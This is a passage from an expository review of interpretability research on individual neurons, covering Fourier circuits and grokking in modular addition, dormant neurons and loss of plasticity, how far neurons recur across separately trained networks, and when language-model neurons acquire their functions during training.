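cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

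The first term in the square brackets is the useful one. It does not contain φ, so all neurons with the same frequency add it in the same way. The other two terms are noise that depends on the phase, and they cancel if the phases are spread evenly. Three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to cancel them exactly. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote in which each neuron's vote is biased but the biases cancel out.

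The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel. When it is close to zero for a pair, neurons of that frequency contribute almost nothing, and the answer has to come from neurons of other frequencies. Even with every frequency present, the factor leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the score is highest at 8, with peaks about half as high at 6 and 10.

A single neuron in this network is thus easy to describe, but identifying the right answer takes a group of neurons with the same frequency and different phases, and usually several such groups. Nanda and colleagues' ablations also support treating groups as the unit of analysis. The team found ten directions in the activation space, two for each key frequency, that combine the activations of many neurons. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

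The class selectivity index, a standard neuron-level measure, would have missed this organisation, which Nanda and colleagues found only because they looked for waves. If we treat the 113 possible sums as classes, the squaring neuron's mean activation for class c is proportional to 1 + cos(wc + 2φ). The index is then about 0.34 at every frequency, so it doesn't distinguish the groups.

### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

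Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them at earlier checkpoints. They split the network's scores into waves of different frequencies, which they could remove separately. This gave them two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the network's performance jumps.

The restricted loss is computed by keeping only a constant and the waves that depend on a + b at the key frequencies, so it measures how well the general method would do by itself. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so this removal should raise the loss only slightly if the network relies on them, and much more if it relies on the general method.

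The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the second phase, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the general method, even though its training and test losses hardly change. Test results improve only in the third phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

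A made-up example shows why the improvement looks sudden. Suppose the memorised part of the network gives a wrong answer a score of 6 for a pair the network has never seen. The network keeps getting the pair wrong while the general method raises the right answer's score from 0 to 5. If the memorised part then shrinks and the wrong answer's score falls to 4, the network gets the pair right, although most of the change in scores happened earlier.

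Weight decay seems to drive the switch because the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a restriction that discourages complicated solutions), the networks did not grok. With enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together, with no delay.

The measures are limited because they depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the finished network, and they do not predict when the jump will happen. They also remove waves from the scores instead of removing neurons. Studying single neurons helped reveal the network's method, but tracking how it developed required a measure that combined the output of all the neurons.

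He and colleagues also saw three stages when they held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, but they class one as memorisation and two as generalisation. Their network's weights kept growing while the test loss dropped sharply, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' transformer shrank throughout circuit formation and cleanup. The total size of the weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate which stage a network has reached.

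The network memorised the training pairs in two stages. It first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. It memorised those pairs afterwards.

### How a neuron comes to its frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. Research by He and colleagues shows that these frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the starting weights largely determine which one dominates.

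Each frequency has a magnitude and a phase in the incoming weights, and another magnitude and phase in the outgoing weights. Let φ be the incoming phase, ψ the outgoing phase, and D = 2φ − ψ the mismatch between them. In the finished network, D is zero. During training, a frequency's growth rate is proportional to cos(D), so the frequency grows fastest when D is zero. The phases change at a speed proportional to sin(D), which brings D towards zero.

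Growth also speeds up as the magnitudes increase, so a small early lead can become decisive. Suppose two frequencies start with equal magnitudes, one with a mismatch of 10 degrees and the other with 80. The cosines of these angles are 0.98 and 0.17, so the first frequency initially grows almost six times as fast. By the time the second has aligned its phases, the first may be far ahead. He and colleagues call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its initial magnitude and mismatch.

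The proof covers early training with small initial weights, mainly for neurons that square their input. Under these conditions the neurons hardly influence one another, so frequencies compete separately within each neuron. When a network groks, all the frequencies in a neuron grow during memorisation, at different speeds, and weight decay later removes most of those that lose the competition.

However, a ReLU neuron does not always settle on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with one neuron, trained on the whole addition table without weight decay. One neuron can't learn the table, but researchers had asked whether its weights would still always end up at a single frequency.

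Memana's counterexample starts with a neuron that fires for only one pair, 0 + 0, and whose outgoing weights lower the score for the right answer. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by reducing the neuron's activation. If the outgoing weights start large enough, the activation reaches zero before they can change direction. The neuron is then dead, like the dead ReLU units described earlier, so its weights never change again and remain an equal mixture of all frequencies.

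An appendix, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, describes another failure in which the neuron keeps firing for a single pair and memorises its answer. Both failures have a positive probability under random initial weights, but the proofs don't show how common they are. The failures depend on ReLU having a range where its gradient is zero, which squaring lacks. They therefore don't contradict He and colleagues' theory, but they show that it can't extend to every ReLU neuron.

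### When a network stops learning

A large network can usually do without a few neurons that have stopped firing, but it may lose a large share of its neurons if it trains for a long time on changing data.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a network loses its ability to learn over a long series of small tasks. In each task, a convolutional network learned to tell apart two kinds of picture from ImageNet, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so a decline in accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier data.

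Accuracy fell to about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden neurons. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. In another test, a larger network learned the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset five at a time. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs.

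In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and its performance can decline even when the task stays the same. A simulated four-legged robot improved at walking for about 3 million training steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed at every attempt, and most of the neurons in its network had become almost inactive.

### Measuring dormant neurons

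Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score for this kind of inactivity:

score = (the neuron's mean absolute activation) / (the average of this value over all neurons in its layer)

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If the four neurons in a layer have mean absolute activations of 5, 2.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the layer's average is 2, so their scores are 2.5, 1.25, 0.24 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, only the last neuron is dormant. Dividing by the average makes layers comparable, but it also leaves the scores unchanged if every neuron in the layer becomes ten times less active.

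The score also measures only how active a neuron is, not whether its activity carries information. A neuron that always outputs 5 could have the highest score in its layer.

Sokar and colleagues tracked dormant neurons in DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games by estimating the future reward from each possible action. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. Neurons that became dormant mostly stayed that way, and deleting them during training did not affect how well the program played.

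To find out why neurons became dormant, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they reshuffled the labels periodically, with a sharp increase at each shuffle. The targets in DQN also change, because the network calculates them partly from its own estimates of later rewards. Dormancy still grew when DQN learned from a fixed collection of recorded games, but fell when they also fixed its targets. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

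Sokar and colleagues then developed ReDo, which regularly resets the dormant neurons. It gives each one new random incoming weights so that it can fire again, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it has no effect on the network's answers at first. Across 17 games, ReDo reduced dormancy and improved scores more than weight decay or resetting a whole layer. Making the network two or four times as wide helped much less, and about the same percentage of its neurons became dormant.

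These results show a limit of ablation, which measures what a neuron contributes now. Deleting a dormant neuron does no damage, so it seems unimportant by this measure. But resetting it can help the network learn later, because plasticity depends on what the neuron could contribute after more training.

### Is dormancy a cause or a symptom?

ReDo's success suggests that dormancy is partly a cause of poor learning. Sokar and colleagues also found that a network with many dormant neurons learned to imitate a good player less well than a newly initialised one, but the two networks differed in all their weights, not only in how many neurons were dormant. As a control for ReDo, Sokar and colleagues reset random neurons or the most active ones, and performance collapsed. This shows that resets should spare useful neurons. It doesn't show that dormancy caused the poor learning, because any reset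 also introduces new random weights.

Dohare and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, rearranging the pixels in a new way for each task, and found evidence both for and against dead neurons as the cause of lost plasticity. After 800 tasks, up to 25% of the neurons were dead, meaning they output zero for every image in a sample of 2,000. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser had about 60% dead neurons and lost much more plasticity. However, networks trained with dropout also lost more plasticity than ordinary ones, even though their share of dead neurons was similar, so dead neurons can't explain that difference.

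Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, also resets neurons but chooses them differently. It multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the total size of its outgoing weights and keeps a running average of the result. A neuron that fires strongly but has tiny outgoing weights can qualify for a reset, even though its dormancy score would be high. In the CIFAR-100 network, the last hidden layer of 512 neurons had only about one reset every 200 training steps, but this was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that test.

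Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continual source of randomness. Their results don't fully support this, because a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also preserved plasticity over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, though it worked less well on the digits.

Later researchers have questioned the dormancy score. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the result depends on the inputs and threshold, so a neuron that looks dormant on one set of inputs may fire on another. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that ReDo and similar methods worked better in games with several players when they selected neurons by a different criterion, called stagnation.

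*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) proposes measuring a neuron's firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which it is active. A ReLU neuron that never fires contributes nothing. One that always fires only passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network loses the benefit of its nonlinearity. Knowing whether a neuron fired gives the most information about the input, one bit, when its firing rate is 50%. At 5% it gives about 0.29 bits, and at 0% or 100% it gives none.

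ReDo worked well for Atari games but did poorly on image classification in Robine and colleagues' tests, possibly because the dormancy score misses neurons that always fire. On the ImageNet tasks, ReDo got rid of most neurons that never fired, but many of the others ended up firing on 75 to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, it ended with 62.3% of neurons dormant, compared with 50.0% in ordinary training, and accuracy was lower too.

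Robine and colleagues tested the importance of firing rates more directly by controlling them. They added an adjustable constant to each neuron's weighted sum. After each batch, they raised the constant by 0.001 if the neuron had fired too rarely and lowered it by 0.001 if it had fired too often. This changes how often a neuron fires without erasing what it has learned.

Keeping every neuron's activity near 50% gave higher accuracy than continual backpropagation on both image tests, and higher accuracy than retraining from scratch on CIFAR-100. This is stronger evidence that neuron activity affects learning than the evidence from resetting neurons. But the improvement on the ImageNet tasks was only about one percentage point, because batch normalisation and weight decay had already prevented most of the networks' loss of plasticity.

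Even a layer of well-balanced neurons could be redundant. If two neurons each fire on 50% of inputs, but always the same ones, the second adds no information about the input. Dohare and colleagues therefore also measured a layer's effective rank, which is roughly the number of neurons needed to produce its output, and found that it fell as plasticity declined. In Robine and colleagues' ImageNet tests, effective rank was 92 for ordinary training and between 257 and 333 for the methods that combined batch normalisation with weight decay. On CIFAR-100, however, effective rank didn't distinguish better methods from worse ones.

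Weight size is no more consistent. Dohare and colleagues found that weights grew as plasticity declined, but Robine and colleagues found that the networks with the most dormant neurons on CIFAR-100 had the smallest weights. Dormant neurons receive no gradient to counteract weight decay, so their weights shrink.

Dormancy is therefore best seen as one of several mechanisms of plasticity loss. It results from training on changing targets and can make later learning harder, but a network can also lose plasticity without it. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two other mechanisms. Optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, which may point in the wrong direction after the task changes. The effective learning rate, the size of the training steps relative to the size of the weights, can also become too small. If the weights double and the steps stay the same size, each step changes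 the network half as much in proportion.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use the effective learning rate to connect loss of plasticity with grokking. They suggest that a network that has only memorised its training data and one stuck with what it learned from old data have the same problem, because neither is changing its internal representations enough. One of their measures of this change compares which neurons fire on a fixed set of inputs at two points in training. Although it is built from the activity of single neurons, it measures change across the whole layer.

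In modular addition, keeping the weights at a fixed size and temporarily raising the learning rate could trigger grokking at any point in training. The learning rates that did so also changed the network's representations faster. The same treatment improved results in reinforcement learning and in image classifiers whose training set grew over time. It is therefore plausible that late learning and stopped learning are connected, though they could respond to the same treatment for different reasons.

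## Do separately trained networks develop the same neurons?

In the modular addition networks, the random starting weights largely determined which frequency each neuron settled on. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends this result to a wider class of tasks in which a network learns to combine elements of a mathematical group. A description of one neuron in such a network applies only to a single training run. With another random seed, the neuron in the same position would probably have a different frequency, even if the network added numbers by the same method.

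Researchers can reuse a description of a neuron from one model to the next if the same neurons form in every training run. But if most neurons are specific to one run, researchers learn little about what networks learn in general from describing them one by one, and have to start again with every new model.

### Pairing neurons by their activations

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different seeds to find out how many neurons recur across networks. The copies' accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

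The researchers ran the same images through two copies and correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the same layer of the other copy. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two neurons always rise and fall in proportion and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. It ignores the size of the activations, which can differ a lot between copies. For example, the activations of a neuron for horizontal lines averaged 121.8 in one copy, while those of similar neurons in two others averaged about 27.

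In the first convolutional layer, 83% of the neurons had a match with a correlation above 0.5. The share fell to 63%, 37% and 8% in the next three layers, then rose to 25% in the fifth. Li and colleagues got similar pairs when they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations.

A neuron can lack a good match even if the other network represents the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one pairing matches the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for matching groups of neurons. In one case, four neurons in one network and three in another all responded to green objects.

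They also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other copy, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. These predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, and were only modestly less accurate than predictions using the whole layer. Predictions for the three later layers were poor even without the penalty, and the team could not explain why. At least in the early layers, small groups of neurons seem to carry the same information in both networks but divide it up differently.

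### Comparing whole layers

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares whole layers instead of pairing individual neurons. It represents each neuron by its activations on a fixed set of inputs, so with 10,000 images each neuron is a vector of 10,000 numbers. A layer is then the subspace its neurons span, which contains every weighted sum of them.

Suppose one network has a neuron x for redness and a neuron y for roundness, which vary independently and by the same amount. Another network has neurons that compute x + y and x − y. Each neuron in one network has a correlation of only 0.71 in absolute value with each neuron in the other. But the two layers span the same subspace, because x is half the sum of the second network's neurons and y is half their difference.

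SVCCA detects this kind of agreement in two steps:

1. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each layer's activations vary most. The method keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variation, which removes directions that are mostly noise.
2. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on.

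If the k pairs have correlations ρ₁ to ρₖ, the similarity of the layers is their average:

similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

In the example, both correlations are 1, so the similarity is 1 although no two neurons match well.

Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different seeds to compute four simple functions. The most active neurons in the two networks responded quite differently to the same inputs, but the leading SVCCA directions were nearly identical, apart from their sign.

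In a network trained on CIFAR-10, keeping only the leading 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer left accuracy nearly unchanged. Keeping 25 neurons instead, either the most active ones or a random selection, worked much less well. Even keeping the 100 neurons most closely related to the leading 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those directions, so each direction must draw on several neurons.

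This doesn't show that the neurons are arbitrary. A direction can combine all 512 neurons, so 25 well-chosen directions should do better than 25 neurons in almost any layer. SVCCA is also unaffected by rotations by design, so it would give the same similarity whether or not the individual neurons matched.

Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with its final state. The subspaces of layers near the input stopped changing first and those of later layers followed, though the very top layers did not fit this pattern. Individual neurons could still have changed within a stable subspace. The team used the order in which layers stabilized to save computation, freezing the lower layers one after another during training, which also slightly improved accuracy on new images.

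### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for matching neurons in five GPT-2 medium language models, each with 98,304 neurons and trained from a different random seed. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

With so many candidates, even the best match for an unremarkable neuron may look fairly similar. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other copies by a matrix of random numbers, which is roughly a random rotation, and looked for the best match among the resulting directions. The excess correlation of neuron i is

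excess(i) = average over the other models of [max r(i, neuron) − max r(i, random direction)]

where r is the Pearson correlation and each maximum is the best match in that model. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and its best matches among random directions average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if the value is above 0.5, a cut-off that they admit has no principled basis.

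Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. Neurons that matched well in one copy usually matched well in all of them. Universal neurons tended to have large weights and to fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single thing. Most of those that Gurnee and colleagues examined were easy to interpret and fell into a few families:

| Family | What makes the neuron fire | Where in the model |
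|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | Not reported separately |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | The first three layers |
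| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar features | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | Not reported separately |

There were alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, and many neurons had near duplicates in the same model. Duplicates make it harder to match neurons in one network with those in another.

Besides grouping neurons into these families by what they respond to, Gurnee and colleagues sorted them by their effect on the model's prediction of the next token. Prediction neurons make a related group of tokens more likely, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and suppression neurons make such a group less likely. Suppression neurons for years fire more often when the next token is a year. They may fire when a year is plausible and keep the model from becoming too confident.

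Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model onwards, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. This pattern was very similar in all five copies. So separately trained models can have similar numbers of neurons with a given kind of effect at the same depth, even where few individual neurons match.

One neuron in the last layer had large weights but hardly favoured any token over another. It appears to work through the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. The neuron adds a large vector that has little direct effect on the scores but causes this step to shrink everything else. If the scores of two tokens fall from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, their order stays the same, but the first token is now only 2.7 times as likely as the second, down from 7.4 times. Setting this neuron to high values did make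 the model's predictions less certain. A neuron with a nearly opposite output vector made them more certain, and GPT-2 small contained a similar pair.

Gurnee and colleagues take the small number of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The matching results show that most neurons have no close counterpart in another copy, but this alone doesn't establish their conclusion, because a neuron without a counterpart can still be easy to describe. For instance, the neuron for x + y in the earlier example would fire most on things that are both red and round.

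### Universality in larger models

Universal neurons made up 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, more than three times the share in GPT-2 medium. Larger models might have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the share was only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family that is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compared neurons in language models with up to 30 billion parameters, pairing models of similar size from different families. It counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the fraction that are shared falls by about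 60%. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and showed no such trend, so having more candidates to match doesn't by itself explain the growth.

The paper proposes that the properties most useful for lowering the loss get neurons of their own, which look alike in every network. Less useful properties share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. If the usefulness of the r-th most useful property falls as r^(−β), the number of neurons that different networks have in common should grow as N^(1/β), where N is the total number of neurons. The observed exponents imply a β between about 1.4 and 2. The explanation fits the counts, but the paper assumes this distribution of usefulness rather than deriving it from how networks train.

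It also shows how precise a shared neuron can be. One such neuron in a Pythia model fired on JavaScript, and the researchers used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. They scored the selection with F1, which is 1 if it contains all the JavaScript and nothing else. The shared neuron scored 0.98, and a neuron without a counterpart that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09. This compares only two neurons, but *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports more generally that the more cleanly a neuron separates one underlying property from others, the more likely it is to have a counterpart in another model. This relation held in all the image networks tested and was weaker in language models.

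### When universal neurons appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the excess-correlation test to five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training:

| Training steps | Neurons with an excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

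The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the cut-off, but at every cut-off it grows only slowly during training. Most universal neurons were therefore already present at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, and the experiment can't show how much earlier they formed. These shares are not directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 small, because Nandan and colleagues compared models two at a time instead of averaging over four, and used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million.

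More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal later. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in layers 2 to 5. This measure is based only on whether a neuron has a good match at both checkpoints, so a neuron whose function changed in the same way in two models would count as persistent.

When Nandan and colleagues ablated the universal neurons by setting them to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially and its loss rose. The effect was largest in the first layer. They report that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed very little, which is hard to believe, since it would mean that the model works almost as well without about 95% of its MLP neurons. They also call these neurons a control group, so they may have ablated only a sample of them. Even if they ablated equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons,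 the comparison would need to account for the size of the weights. Universal neurons tend to have larger weights than others in the same layer, so ablating them would probably have a larger effect whether or not other models had similar neurons.

The coordinates of the residual stream also become slightly more alike across networks during training, although no nonlinearity acts on them separately. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched the coordinates of one Pythia model with those of other language models. The average correlation was 0.27. It was 0.25 after a random rotation and much higher after the best rotation found. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the advantage over a random rotation was close to zero before training and grew until the end. The advantage was small but consistent, so the coordinates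 are not completely arbitrary. Some of this agreement may come from the MLP neurons that add to them.

### The same method in different parts

Two networks can also solve a task by the same steps without having matching parts. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits, the small sets of connected components that a model relies on for a task. In one task, the model has to complete "John and Mary went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

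The circuit for this task consists mainly of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy the remaining name into the prediction. Another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Heads often lost their roles in this way while others took over, yet the model continued to do the task. To check whether its method had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the circuit. These measures stayed fairly stable, and the heads responsible for the last step always accounted for more than 70% of the effect.

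This experiment tracked attention heads across training checkpoints rather than comparing neurons across random seeds. But the Pythia models of different sizes were trained separately, and the same main steps appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though the kinds of head involved differed slightly. Separately trained models can therefore learn the same method for a simple task. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

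Separately trained models don't fully agree even in their outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of language models with different seeds became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. The smaller models never converged again. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rarer words and content words.

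Replacing neurons with learned features doesn't remove the dependence on seeds either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, changing only the autoencoder's seed. In one case, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually, but they reflect subspaces that do recur and that each autoencoder divides up differently. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among neurons in the early layers of AlexNet.

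The evidence that separately trained networks share subspaces and methods for simple tasks is stronger than the evidence that they share particular neurons. Some neurons recur, and these are often the easiest to interpret, but they are a small minority in the language models tested so far. It is therefore best to treat a description of a neuron as a fact about one network until someone finds a matching neuron in another.

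## When do neurons in language models acquire their functions, and do they keep them?

A description of a neuron may hold for only part of a network's training, because the weights keep changing until training ends. Researchers who studied language models with publicly released checkpoints found that many neurons take on recognisable functions early, but it is less clear whether they keep them. In the most detailed study, the set of neurons that responded most to a given piece of Python was still changing after two trillion tokens, long after the model had stopped getting better at predicting the tokens that the piece requires. Other researchers found small groups of neurons that mostly persist, but much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams counted different things.

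### Early specialisation

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) followed neurons whose weighted sums have an unusual distribution. They collected each neuron's sums over a body of text and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to form that curve. Neurons with a large distance, usually the top 1% in their layer, are called Wasserstein neurons.

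These neurons tend to produce very different sums for similar inputs. One in Pythia-1.4B, for example, separates "for" from "the". In most of the pairs it separates best, both sums are negative. ReLU would turn both into 0, but Pythia uses GELU, which, like Swish, gives small negative outputs for negative sums. GELU turns a sum of −0.5 into about −0.15 and a sum of −3 into almost exactly 0, so the difference still reaches later layers.

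Kong and colleagues traced the neurons with the largest distances in fully trained Pythia models back through training. These neurons' distances rose sharply in the first 25,000 steps (about 50 billion tokens, or roughly a sixth of training). Their weights changed faster than average early on and more slowly than average afterwards. Because the team chose the neurons by their final distance, the results don't show whether other neurons had large distances earlier in training and then lost them.

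To find out what the Wasserstein neurons do, the team set only their negative sums to zero, which erases the difference between −0.5 and −3. Doing this to 1% of the neurons in each layer of three larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B) made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As a control, the team did the same to the neurons with the smallest distances. They had to alter between 20% and 50% of these neurons to make the models equally bad at predicting ordinary text, yet the models' grammar stayed largely intact. On eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, the control did more harm in Llama, raising errors by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the Wasserstein neurons.

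The team also repeated the intervention on the same neurons at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, and it damaged grammar more as the neurons' distances increased during training. This is better evidence than the timing alone that the neurons acquired a role in grammar, since many things improve early in training.

Broader patterns in what neurons respond to also seem to form early. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) mapped the neurons of OLMo-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, at eight points in training between 1 billion and 3,896 billion tokens. The maps show how strongly each neuron responds to a text's language, its topic and what Nordfors calls its archetype, a pattern of relations that occurs in many fields, such as a tipping point. Language is most prominent in the first and last layers, archetypes in the middle layers, and topics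 in between. The bands of layers where archetypes and topics are prominent were visible by 51 billion tokens, just over 1% of the way through, sharpened until about 500 billion and then stayed the same.

These maps are hard to evaluate because Nordfors doesn't describe the method used to make them. Each map is also scaled separately, so it shows which layers respond most to archetypes at one point in training, but not whether the response has grown since the previous map. And a band can stay in place while the neurons in it change, because the map would look the same if two neurons in the same layer swapped functions.

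Nordfors also used a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, to test whether the neurons have the effects that the maps suggest. Zeroing about 4% of its neurons, chosen for their response to tipping points, stopped the model from naming that pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem. The model still recognised the subject as ecology, and zeroing random neurons did not have this effect. However, with the chosen neurons zeroed, the model also described the text as nonsense, so the change may have disturbed more than one concept. The paper's suggestion that this arrangement is the mechanism of language models' intelligence goes far beyond what demonstrations with four archetypes can support.

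Neurons used for several languages may also become more important as developers improve their models. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that newer versions of a model tended to have a higher ratio of neurons that mattered in all six languages tested to neurons that mattered in only some. But the paper made this comparison across separately released models, so it doesn't show neurons changing function within one training run.

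### The same label in models of different sizes

A neuron's function can also depend on the size of the model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small transformers, with 0.4 million to 57 million non-embedding parameters, and looked for neurons whose activations distinguished one role from the others. They set those neurons' weights to zero, trained each model further to answer questions about sentences, and scored its answers about that role.

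Removing agent neurons lowered the score for agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that these neurons start to interfere with the task as models get larger. They repeated the experiment with five seeds in GPT-2 and Pythia models and found a similar trend. Removing time neurons lowered the score for time in all four small models, by 2.4 to 4.9 points.

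The result for time neurons is weak. It comes from a single run per model, and every reported score for time is a multiple of about 2.4 points, which is consistent with a test of 41 questions about time, each marked right or wrong. If so, the drops amount to one or two answers. The models also learned the task after losing the neurons, so the experiment measures how well they could learn without those neurons, not how much they had been using them. Still, the results for agents are a reason not to assume that neurons with the same tuning have the same effect in a larger model.

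### Measuring drift in a code model

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the neurons that carry a representation change but the animal's behaviour stays the same. They have observed this over days and weeks. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for it in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming with 147,456 neurons. The study compares 35 checkpoints from between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens, while the learning rate was constant.

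Wilam tracked 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for", the built-in function "len" and list comprehensions. For each construct, a program generated prompts in which it plays its normal role and prompts in which the same token appears elsewhere, such as "for" inside a comment. Wilam rescaled each neuron's activations by how much they normally vary at that kind of position, then subtracted the neuron's average on the second group of prompts from its average on the first. The difference shows how much the neuron responds to the construct rather than to the word. The 5% of neurons with the largest differences, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers. Turnover is the share of carriers that are no longer in the set at a later checkpoint.

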